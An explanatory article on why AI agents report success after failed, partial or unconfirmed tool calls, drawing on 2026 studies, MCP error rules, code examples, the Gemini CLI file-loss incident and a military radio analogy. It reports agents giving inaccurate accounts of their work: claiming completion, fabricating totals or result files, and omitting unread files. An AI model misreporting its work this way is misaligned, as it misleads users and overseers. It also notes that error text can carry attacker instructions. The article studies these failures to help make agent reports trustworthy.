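# How AI agents come to report success after failed, partial or unacknowledged actions, and the parallel in degraded military communications

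## From a tool call to a status report

An AI agent is a language model (a program that replies to text with text) that can also operate other software. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as changing a flight, refunding a customer or messaging a list of recipients. The agent works through the steps and then writes a short account of what it did. Most users see only that account. They do not check the booking in the airline's database, because they used the agent to avoid that work.

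An agent's account of what it did can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to a card, while the database has no record of either. A *false success report* is an agent's statement that it completed an action when the state of the system shows that it did not. An *honest failure* is a failed task that the agent reports as failed or unresolved. Advani's examples include the statement "I'm unable to apply that override" and a transfer to a human colleague. The difference matters more to the customer than the failure itself, because a customer who sees a crash or a refusal knows to try something else. After a false success report, the order stays open, the refund never comes, and nobody investigates until the damage has grown.

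Armed forces face a similar problem. A headquarters can transmit an order over a radio link that an enemy is jamming, and its log will show the transmission whether or not anyone heard it. An agent that sends an order over such a link may report that the order arrived when it did not.

### How an agent acts

The model only reads and writes text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines it as a trained network that takes a context and returns a completion, and adds that "it never acts on its own". The *harness*, the conventional program around the model, carries out the actions. A *tool call* is a structured request by which the model has outside software do something, such as send a message or change a record. It names one of the available tools and supplies the details, such as the recipient and text of a message.

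The work then runs in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a description of each tool. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the matching code, adds the output to the conversation history, and sends the whole history back. The model reads it and replies again, perhaps with another call. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as a contract in which the model makes a request, code outside the model carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation.

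The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. The harness in *Coding or Cheating?* returns the first such reply to the user as the final answer. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same convention to robots, where the closing text also reports the outcome. The same text therefore ends the loop and reports on the work, and the basic loop does not check it against the state of the database or the room. A designer can add such a check. The robot harness has an evaluation tool and does not leave its use up to the model.

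Some runs also stop before the agent has finished its answer. Anthropic lists a length limit and a refusal among the reasons. Tools that run on its own servers can also cause a pause after too many rounds, which leaves the work incomplete. A harness that treats every stop as an ending will show the user the last text of an unfinished run. The way a run signals its end can also affect how much of the work gets done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested eight deployments in 12 scenarios and checked success in the environment rather than relying on the agents' reports. The task completion rate was 13.0 points lower for agents that had to report through a marker than for agents whose runs relied on the no-tool-call convention (interval 7.1 to 19.4).

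The model's only information about its action is the text that the harness returns, and a programmer decides what that text contains. Anthropic's guide *Handle tool calls* requires each result to carry an identifier that ties it to the call. The content and an error flag are optional, so an empty result with no flag is valid. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, leaves the format of the result to the developer.

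That guide also demonstrates the problem, presumably unintentionally. Its sample email function prints the recipient and the text, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". The sample reply at the end of the exercise tells the user "I've sent that email to Bob". A comment in the code warns programmers that the function is a stand-in, but a model normally gets only the tool's description and the returned string, and the reply is correct on that evidence. A model in a production system is in the same position when a layer of software catches a real error and passes on something milder, which is a *swallowed error*.

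### What happened and what the agent read

To keep the action apart from the news of the action, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe every tool call with four symbols:

- *a*, the action that the agent dispatches;
- *r*, the response that the tool returns to the agent;
- *S*, the true state of the world before the dispatch;
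- *S′*, the true state of the world after it.

In the airline case, *a* is the request to refund $686, *S* is a database without the refund, *S′* is whatever the database holds afterwards, and *r* is the text that the agent reads. They call a tool atomic if and only if

*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

which means that the response faithfully describes the change from the first state to the second. The word comes from databases, where an atomic transaction either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. The formula is a little looser than that. A tool that updates three rows out of five and returns "three of five updated" satisfies it, although the paper's own gloss asks for an action that visibly succeeds or visibly fails. For the truth of reports the formula is the more useful of the two, because an agent can describe a half-finished action correctly as long as *r* describes the half.

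Real tools often break the condition. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues distinguish the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent learns the result. They name four ways the two can diverge. A timeout can occur after the system has begun or even finished the work. A finished change can stay invisible for a while, so a check reads old data. A compound action can take effect only in part while the tool still returns a success code. Another process can alter the record after the agent last reads it, so an action that fitted the old state fails.

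To judge an action by *S′*, we need a definition of success. They call it the *postcondition*, a test *C*(*S′*) that equals 1 only if the state shows every expected effect, fully and correctly. For an invoice, the row must exist, and its number and amount must match the request. A program that checks only for the row would approve a half-written invoice. Somebody has to write *C* for each task, because the sender's intent can't be inferred from the tool call alone. Their wrapper, which checks the system before it retries, depends on that work.

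The notation has no symbol for the agent's final report, which must also be compared with *r*. Errors can arise between *S′* and *r*, when the tool returns a misleading answer, or between *r* and the report, when the tool's answer is accurate but the agent claims more than it read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) has a clear case of the second. An agent ran a start-up test of a plugin in isolation, with a mock client in place of the real one, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. No layer of software had hidden anything from the agent, but the tool's response covered only the isolated test.

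An agent's report can mislead by omission as well as by exaggeration. In the review tasks of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In some, the agent claimed a complete review, which its own context contradicted. In others, it did not mention the unread files.

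### True states and possible reports

When the agent writes its report, the request may never have arrived, the system may have refused it, the work may still be running, or the system may have done part or all of it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) builds a test environment on a similar list: absent, committed, late, partial and duplicated. Li's "absent" covers both lost and refused requests. Both leave the system in the same condition, but the agent needs to resend a lost request and usually needs to change a refused one. The agent sees only an acknowledgment, an error or a timeout, and a timeout can occur in several of these states.

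Against each true state stand four things the agent can say.

| True state | Report: "done" | Report: "failed" | Report: "partly done" | Report: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | False success report | Honest failure | False success report for the part claimed | Honest failure |
| Refused | False success report | Honest failure | False success report for the part claimed | Honest failure |
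| Still running | False success report, at least for now | False failure report if the work later finishes; duplicate action if someone repeats it | True only if some effects already stand | Accurate |
| Partly done | False success report | Right about the whole, wrong about the finished parts; duplicate action if someone repeats everything | Honest failure, if it names the right parts | Honest failure |
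| Done | True success report | False failure report; duplicate action if someone repeats it | False failure report for the part denied; duplicate action if someone repeats that part | No false claim; duplicate action if someone repeats it without checking |

In a false failure report, the agent says that an action failed when the system shows that it took effect. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* records both agents that claim completion too early and agents that still report "unfinished" after the work is complete. A false failure report can cause harm because the agent may repeat the action, for example by charging a card again. Li counts such a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because the customer still paid twice for a time. Li also treats "completed" as an overclaim where a duplicate remains in the system, so the "done" in the bottom row is safe only if it means that the action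 took effect exactly once.

In the row for running work, whether a report is true depends on when the state is checked. In one of Li's tests, the service carries out a timed-out request 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it. If the agent writes "failed" after one minute, its report is correct at that point but false 30 seconds later. The definition of *S′* as the state "after" the action therefore has to specify how long after.

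*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores task completion separately from completion with a correct report. Agents act in simulated houses, see only first-person images, get no signal that an action worked, and must end with a report. Each episode gets a score *W* of 1 if the world meets the goal, and a score *B* of 1 if the agent also ends with a report that matches the hidden state. An agent that switches on a lamp as asked but runs out of steps before reporting earns *W* without *B*. Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, had nearly the same *W*, 40.4% and 39.9%, but their *B* scores were 37.1% and 17.4%.

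InternVL3.5-38B often ran out of steps without reporting anything, and the table has no column for that outcome. The gap between *W* and *B* also doesn't show when an agent claims success for work it hasn't done, because both scores are then zero, so Chen and colleagues count false reports separately. These agents had to judge the room from pictures, which is harder than reading a response after every call, as an office agent does. Still, the result shows that doing the work and reporting it correctly are separate abilities, and that a single success rate can hide the difference.

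### "All units informed"

In this invented example, a headquarters uses an agent to send messages for its staff. An officer asks it to tell twelve units that their route has changed, and the agent makes twelve tool calls. Units 1 to 9 each acknowledge from their own radio desk and repeat the new route. The call to Unit 10 returns an error. The call to Unit 11 times out, meaning no answer came before the harness stopped waiting. The message to Unit 12 goes through a relay, which stores messages and passes them on, and the relay returns "accepted for delivery". The agent reports, "All units informed."

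In *S*, every unit has the old route. The postcondition is that every unit has the new route. Nine responses support this for nine units, and each of the other three undermines a different part of the statement.

The agent wrote "All" even though its history contained an error response that contradicted it. Nothing about the Unit 10 call was hidden from the agent, so any loss of accuracy about that call happened between *r* and the report.

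After the timeout, the agent cannot safely report as fact that Unit 11 was informed. The message may have arrived and only the reply been lost, or the message may never have left. The agent has no evidence to tell which happened.

Reporting Unit 12 as "informed" is unsafe because the message went through a relay. The relay's reply may be accurate, but it confirms only that the relay has taken charge of the message. It doesn't show whether Unit 12 has read the message or will read it before setting off, which is a different part of *S′*. This is an *ambiguous acknowledgment*, a reply that fits more than one true state of the action.

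If the error is accurate, between nine and eleven units have the new route and the agent's report of success is false. But an error can also be wrong, since Li's list of faults includes a server error that arrives after the service has already done the work. If the agent treats all three responses as inconclusive, each of the three units may or may not have the route, which gives 2³ = 8 possible states. "All units informed" is true in one of them. Even then the agent would have been right by luck, which would not be a good reason for an officer to trust its later reports.

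"Three units not informed" would be no better supported, and it could lead someone to send the messages again. Repeating "take the northern road" would not change what a unit does, but a unit that reads "start an hour later than planned" twice may start two hours late.

In Li's test environment, an agent's final report has a status and a separate list of operations with uncertain outcomes. With a report like this one, an officer would know which three of the twelve units to call: "Nine units have acknowledged the new route. The call to Unit 10 returned an error. Unit 11 has not answered and may or may not have the message. A relay has accepted the message for Unit 12, but the unit has not confirmed it."

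## Errors that never reach the model as errors

In the example of the twelve units, the agent could read that the call to Unit 10 had failed. It could do so only because every piece of software from the radio relay to the model had passed the failure on. These include the relay, the code of the messaging tool, often a command shell, the harness, and sometimes a second agent. Any of them can turn the same failure into text that reads like success.

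### From the relay to the model

Suppose the relay has no route to Unit 10. A web service answers each request with a status code, where 200 means success and numbers from 400 upwards mean an error, followed by a body of text. Some programmers use the code only for the exchange between the two computers. The relay received a valid request and answered it, so the code is 200, and the bad news goes in the body:

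```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

{"delivered": false, "error": "no route to Unit 10"}
```

A tool that checks only the first line of a response will return "sent" to the model. If the tool also returns the body, the model at least has a chance to detect the error.

The tool's own code can lose more than that. Many programming languages signal a failure by raising an exception, which stops the program unless the programmer has written code to catch it. Programmers often catch exceptions just to prevent a crash. This function is supposed to list the messages that the relay has not delivered:

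```python
def undelivered_messages():
    try:
        return relay.list_undelivered()
    except ConnectionError:
        return []
```

If the connection to the relay fails, the function returns an empty list, just as it does when the relay has delivered everything. A careful agent that runs this check after sending its twelve messages will conclude that all of them arrived. A more capable model would make the same mistake, because the text it receives contains no trace of the failure.

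Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands and returns an exit code, with zero for success. When one command passes its output to another through a pipe, the common shell Bash by default reports only the exit code of the last one:

```
python send_orders.py | tee send.log
```

When a script's output is piped to `tee`, which copies it into a log file, the exit code is zero if `tee` succeeds, even if the script crashes. The `pipefail` setting prevents this, but someone has to switch it on.

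Agents also write commands that mask errors. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, an agent tried to move files with a long chain of commands ending in `|| true`, which makes the chain count as successful even if one of the moves fails. The agent still noticed the problem because the output contained a fatal error message, and it said it would run the moves again.

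The printed text was the only safeguard in that case, and harnesses often shorten long output to save space. If a script prints its list of failed deliveries at the end and the harness keeps only the beginning, the model sees only the successes and may invent the rest. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, one programmer described tools in which the model did not know whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut the output until it was useless. This is an anecdote, and the programmer did not name the tools.

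In larger systems, the main agent may hand part of the job to a sub-agent and read only its closing message. Suppose a sub-agent contacts Units 7 to 12, sees the error for Unit 10 and still writes "Messages sent to Units 7 to 12". The main agent receives that sentence as the tool response *r* and may repeat the false report in good faith.

An error can also disappear after the model has read it. Long runs fill up the context, the text that the model can take in at once. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes how some developers clear old tool results to make room, while others argue that failed actions should stay so that the model doesn't repeat them. The choice also affects the final report, since an error from the fifth step may have been cleared by the eightieth.

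### Protocol errors and tool errors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client on the agent's side sends the calls and receives the answers. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, defines two ways to report a failure.

A protocol error occurs when the agent asks for a tool that does not exist, the request is malformed or the server has a fault. The server then sends an error with a numeric code instead of a result. A tool execution error covers problems such as a failed call to a remote service, a departure date in the past or a broken business rule. The server reports it as an ordinary completed result, with an explanation in the text and a field called `isError` set to true.

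The form of an error affects whether it reaches the model. The specification says clients *should* pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call, but only that they *may* pass on protocol errors. The documentation of the protocol's TypeScript toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, goes further and describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". A programmer who picks the wrong form can therefore hide a failure from the model while following the specification.

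*Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to amend the Model Context Protocol, moves invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool execution errors so that the model can correct them. In its example, a model tries to book a flight for a past date. If the model can read that the date must be in the future, it can choose another one. The July specification lists such input errors under `isError`.

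A call that gets no answer fits neither form well. When the client stops waiting, client-side software produces the timeout error. Under the general rules of the July specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), programmers should make sure that nobody can mistake such a local error for one from the other side. The rules leave standard codes for common cases to future versions. The difference matters for a call like the one to Unit 11, where the timeout shows only that the client stopped waiting.

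Many developers don't write their own harness and use a framework, a ready-made one. Woo and colleagues surveyed how these handle failed tools in October 2026:

- The OpenAI Agents SDK turns an exception into a message to the model. The default text begins "An error occurred while running the tool", and developers can replace the function that writes it.
- LangChain offers components for handling tool errors and for retrying failed tools.
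- Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a script that adds context after a failed call.

They also looked at several inference engines, the programs that run the model, and at gateways that sit in front of them. None of these engines or gateways rewrote or annotated failed results.

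The model can still see an exception that has been converted to a sentence, so these defaults are better than reporting nothing. But they work only on exceptions that reach the framework. The `undelivered_messages` function above catches its own exceptions and returns an empty list, which looks like a normal result to the framework.

### What a program can learn from a failed result

A harness could guard against some of these errors by checking every result before the model reads it. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examined how well such a check can work. Mehan drew 54 projects from the public MCP registry, found 15 that advertised a remote server, and got responses from ten of those servers. Harmless bad requests produced 21 failures. Ten of the failed requests named a nonexistent tool, seven contained an argument of the wrong type, three contained an invalid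 value, and one lacked authentication.

Mehan read each answer twice. The first reading covered only the typed fields, such as `isError` and the numeric codes, which ordinary software can evaluate without understanding language. The second also covered the text.

| What the client needs to know | Typed fields only | Text as well |
|---|---|---|
| Did the call fail? | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| What kind of response makes sense, such as a corrected request or a stop? | 8 | 19 |
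| What was the cause? | 0 | 19 |
| Which tool, argument or credential is at fault? | 0 | 18 |
| What exactly would repair the request? | 0 | 0 |
| Is a repeat safe, and when? | 0 | 0 |

The three failures missing from the first row are what Mehan calls success-shaped errors, in which the text reports a failure but the typed result does not. A model that reads the text could still catch them, but a harness that counts errors would log three successes. The eight failures in the second row all carried the same code for a faulty request. Servers had used it for five calls to nonexistent tools and three calls with invalid arguments, so the code could not distinguish the two.

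Almost all the useful information was therefore in the text. Mehan found the same pattern in the source code of ten projects, where all 12 places that built an `isError` result explained the error in text and none added a standard error code. This leaves the model to interpret the error.

The sample is small, and one person did the coding. Mehan also recorded the answers as one client library presented them, which may differ from what the servers sent. The last row needs the most caution. To avoid doing damage, Mehan caused no timeouts, overloads or half-finished changes, which are the cases in which a client most needs to know whether it can safely repeat a call. The zero for the typed fields follows from the standard, which has no field for this information. The zero for the text applies only to the harmless errors in the sample.

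In a side experiment with 21 failures, adding a code for the cause of each failure did not help two small models choose the preferred response. The larger model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, chose it in 42 of 105 decisions without the code and 39 with it. The smaller one, a Qwen model, went from 6 to 5. These models are far weaker than the ones companies use for agents, so the experiment suggests at most that a label alone may not be enough.

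### The same error in a different place

Woo and colleagues tested whether it matters where an accurate error message appears in the conversation, using 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of error, each with its own correct next step. After a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, the model should repeat the call. If the error names a value to change, the model should change it and call again. If permission is denied, the model should stop and tell the user. The tools only looked things up, so repeating a call did no harm.

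The first study ran six of the models through 60 invented scenarios. In one version of each scenario, the error stayed in the tool's result, where harnesses normally put it. In the other, the researchers deleted the failed call and its result and restated the error in a note at the end of the user's message. They tested each version with and without a sentence of guidance, such as "Tell the user what happened" for a refusal. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model repeated the call after a temporary fault.

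| Model | Tool result | Tool result with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the plain error in the tool's result, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. With the note, all six repeated it almost every time. The score counts only the next action, so it does not show whether a model reported the error honestly. A model that tells the user about a dropped connection instead of trying again has reported honestly, even though it recovered badly.

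Without guidance, the note led two models to keep calling a tool after being refused permission. Qwen2.5-7B stopped in 30% of those cases instead of 100%, and Qwen3-8B in 60% instead of 100%. Guidance fixed this in both, but Llama-3.1-8B, which had hardly ever stopped to begin with, never stopped. Even the sentence "Do not call any tool again" made no difference. The model did stop in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call was left in the conversation and the note was put in a new user message after it.

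The second study tested this form on all 13 models. Llama-3.3-70B showed the clearest difference between the two kinds of note. After a refusal, it stopped in 95% of cases with the unaltered error, in 100% when the failed call stayed and the note came in a new message, but in only 2% when the note replaced the call. For most other models, the two kinds of note worked about equally well. Without the two Llama models that caused the difference, the gap shrank to 0.2 points or less.

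These scenarios were short and tidy. The researchers also injected errors at 30 points in recorded sessions of a coding agent, Qwen Code. In both models they tested, the new message raised the share of correct next steps by 34.4 percentage points over the unaltered error, but only to 55.6% and 57.8%.

In the third study, Woo and colleagues built the new message into an inference engine, which had to recognise failures itself from flags and wording. On the visible errors of ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail on purpose, success rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary faults, where Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 3% to 43%.

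The gain could probably have been larger. The engine's rules attached the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9%, and none to the rest. A client given the exact type of every fault outperformed the engine by 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though it put its guidance in the tool's result, which had been the less effective place in the first two studies. Identifying the fault correctly seems to matter at least as much as where the guidance appears.

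The engine's notes made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of 24 longer tasks with both visible and silent failures. On visible errors, results changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The researchers point out that this benchmark scores the final state after many steps, while a note corrects only one step. Their rules also gave no guidance for a missing tool, one of the benchmark's three visible faults.

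The last test most directly concerns false reports. Qwen Code had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. The service required an access token that the agent did not have, so any result file would have been fabricated. Two models did six such tasks each. With the notes switched on, the agent reported the access problem in all 12 runs, made one request per run and wrote no result file.

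In the 12 runs without the notes, a keyword search found seven in which the agent reported the problem. The agent wrote a fabricated file in two runs with one model and three with the other. The researchers then read the final messages and found faults in four of the seven runs. In one, the agent claimed that the tests had passed after it added an authorization header. In another, it only listed possible causes, and in two it admitted the error but left a fabricated file behind.

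No layer hid anything from the agent in these runs, and the refusal was in the tool's result whether the notes were on or off. The notes added both a new message in the user's turn and an explicit instruction to tell the user what had happened, so the test can't separate the effect of the message's position from that of the instruction. It also covered only one agent and six tasks. Still, 12 out of 12 is a strong result for one extra message, at least for models of this size.

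Woo and colleagues name two risks of using such notes more widely. A note that recommends retrying can cause a duplicate payment if the first attempt went through. Models also give text from a tool more authority when it appears in the user's turn, so an attacker could hide instructions in an error message.

### The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

One well-known loss of files began when a command failed and the agent, Gemini CLI, reportedly did not take the failure into account. Gemini CLI is an open-source coding agent from Google that works through typed commands. The user, Anuraag Gupta, is a product lead at the security firm Cyware who described himself as a product manager experimenting with AI coding, not a developer. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 21 July 2025. Its entry is cautiously worded and relies on a single news report.

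Gupta asked the agent to move the files from his earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project", according to Slashdot's account of his post. The agent issued a command to create the folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, that command failed, and the agent went on as if the folder existed. It then issued a series of move commands, which overwrote all but one of the files. Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, the agent told him that his files were gone.

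Moving files to a missing folder can destroy them without producing an error. If someone moves a single file to a name that no folder has, many systems rename the file. The next move can give the next file the same name and replace the first, and so on until one file is left. A reader in the forum thread *Another AI fail* objected that a move into a missing folder should produce an error and leave the files where they are, which is true of some forms of the command. Repeated overwriting fits the summary in the database, though the summary does not prove that each command ran this way.

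In its closing message, which Gupta published and frontpage reproduces, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. The first claim describes a swallowed error and the second a mistake by the model. Neither is reliable evidence, because the model wrote both after the loss. In the same thread, one commenter argued that a model asked about its reasons will only imitate a person's answer. Another replied that it can at least reread the history of commands and results, which some tools do not show to the user.

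Unlike the folder command, the move commands may not have failed. If each one renamed a file, it did what it was written to do, so a report of success would have been accurate and no layer would have had an error to suppress. The postcondition was that all the files should be in the new folder, which an exit code of zero from a move command does not confirm. Listing the folder before the first move would have shown that it did not exist, whether the shell had hidden the earlier failure or the model had overlooked it.

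## Partial execution and incomplete results

Suppose the agent uses a single tool call to send the new route to the twelve units. An internal fault stops the messaging service after the ninth recipient, so nine units have the new route and three still have the old one. This is *partial execution*, in which only some parts of an action take effect.

A service that completes only part of a request may return a success code because it accepted the request, or an error because it did not finish. Either can mislead the agent. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a batch update that changes some records before it returns an error. An agent that takes such an error to mean that nothing happened will be wrong about the records already changed, and may send the whole batch again.

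An incomplete reading differs from partial execution because it leaves nothing to undo. If an agent asks a directory which units are in the convoy and gets ten of the twelve names, the request has changed nothing in the world, and a better one would return the full list. In the notation of Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, the state is unchanged (*S′* = *S*) and only the result *r* is incomplete.

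The incomplete list becomes a problem when the agent acts on it. The agent sends ten messages, receives ten acknowledgments and reports that all units have the new route, but the units missing from the list were never sent it. Every call returned a success, so a search of the history for errors would find none.

### Why half an action can pass for the whole

Long lists make partial execution likely even when each part is reliable. If each of twelve deliveries succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve succeed is

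0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

In the other 46% of cases, at least one unit misses the message. Usually only one unit (34% of all cases) or two (10%) miss it, so the agent's history will contain ten or eleven successes and very little that looks wrong. Each delivery would need a success rate of about 99.6% to give a 95% chance that all twelve messages arrive.

Independence is a strong assumption for a radio network. If a jammer blocks either every unit or none, the deliveries succeed or fail together, and the chance of complete success is 95%. If failures never coincide, exactly one delivery fails 60% of the time, and the chance of complete success drops to 40%. With 95% reliability per message, the chance that the whole list succeeds can therefore be anywhere from 40% to 95%.

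An agent could check the system afterwards, but, as with the invoice mentioned earlier, finding the row is not enough. Software often creates a record first and fills in its fields in later steps. If it stops in between, the database may hold something like this invented invoice:

```
{"invoice_id": "A-117", "amount": null, "status": "NEW"}
```

The first step creates the row, so only checking the fields that later steps fill in can show whether the write was finished or abandoned.

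Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a test task around this problem, in which an agent must update an invoice row, create a matching record and set the record's status to RECORDED. In their other task, the agent must create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition they wrote for this second task checks the customer's status and activation time but not the welcome message, so a run that never sent the message would still pass.

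Undoing the finished part does not always restore the old state either. Programmers call an action that repairs an earlier one *compensation*. Zhu, Chen and colleagues point out that compensation is a separate operation that can fail, and that deleting a record cannot retract a message already received. If the headquarters cancels the new route, the nine units will still have read it, and some may not receive the cancellation. A check of the final state can also miss an extra action that nobody can reverse, so the history of effects needs checking too.

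### How results lose their parts

Ordinary services often return incomplete or wrong results without an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly faulty requests to 15 public research databases. They could test page limits on 14 of them. When asked for too many records per page, six of the 14 returned fewer records than requested, with the success code 200 and no error.

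Misnamed filters caused larger errors. Ten of the 15 databases ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned an unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. One such name was `organism=human`, where the US biomedical database NCBI expects `human[orgn]`. Eleven of the 15 databases had at least one silent fault. The researchers chose the mistakes, so this figure does not measure how often agents make them.

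In a working system, such faults can stay hidden for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs, in continuous use since March 2026. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, yet people reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites an incident from this work in which a stored error page reached the model as if it were content, and the model wrote a confident analysis of it. Wu studied only one system, and the 70% figure can't account for failures that nobody noticed.

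### The fault experiment of Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured what agents do with faulty results. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has eight tools that work on real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. They wrote 30 tasks that need a minimum of between two and seven tool calls, depending on the task, and gave each task a second route to the answer in case the first failed.

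In each faulted run, the environment made one chosen call go wrong in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing when the agent tried again. The other six faults persisted. Four agents each did 525 faulted runs, for a total of 2,100.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one. It graded an answer as fabricated if the answer asserted a wrong or unsupported value. It graded a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable, stated no result or gave no answer. Under these rules, an agent that writes a wrong total to a file and reports only that it saved the results counts as an honest failure, so the study may miss some false reports.

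| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A ranking by correct answers alone would not show that a user has much more reason to distrust Haiku's wrong answers.

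In one run, an agent had to add up revenue, but a truncated read returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total was $48,750. It had correctly added the rows it received, but it had no evidence that these were all the rows.

The next table gives the results by fault, for all four agents together.

| Fault | What the agent meets | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
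|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | Plausible data with a part missing or altered | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | A refusal by the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | No answer in time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | An unavailable server | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | A refusal for lack of credentials | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
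| Nonzero exit | A failed shell command | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | A missing file or resource | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | A database in use | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial success led to more fabrication than any other fault, both overall and for each agent. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial success.

Permission-denied errors produced the fewest correct answers and the most honest failures, partly because the environment stopped agents from changing the file's permissions themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction on the same 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

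Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their analysis, the fault accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. Both figures are small, and the difference seems to come mostly from one fault, partial success. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than the one between models.

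### Silent ingestion

The nine faults show the agent different text, but they also affect different tools, and some clear when the agent tries again. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran 27 tasks in which they kept the fault at the same call and equally persistent, and changed only the data returned.

| Returned data | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial and misleading | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
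| Valid but empty | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the best evidence in the study that the content of a result causes fabrication. When the agent receives a denial instead of partial data, fabrication falls by 19 points, correct answers rise by about as much, and the share of honest failures hardly changes. The agent probably tries the other route after a denial but sees no reason to look for one after receiving a plausible fragment.

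The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, the rates were 37% and 33%, so a denial reduced fabrication only slightly.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty or incomplete output as valid on first reading, without a retry or a warning, and bases its answer on it. The researchers tested the explanation many people would expect, that an agent retries repeatedly, gets confused and finally makes something up. They counted how often agents repeated a visibly failing call, using only the faults that persisted.

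| Repeats of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

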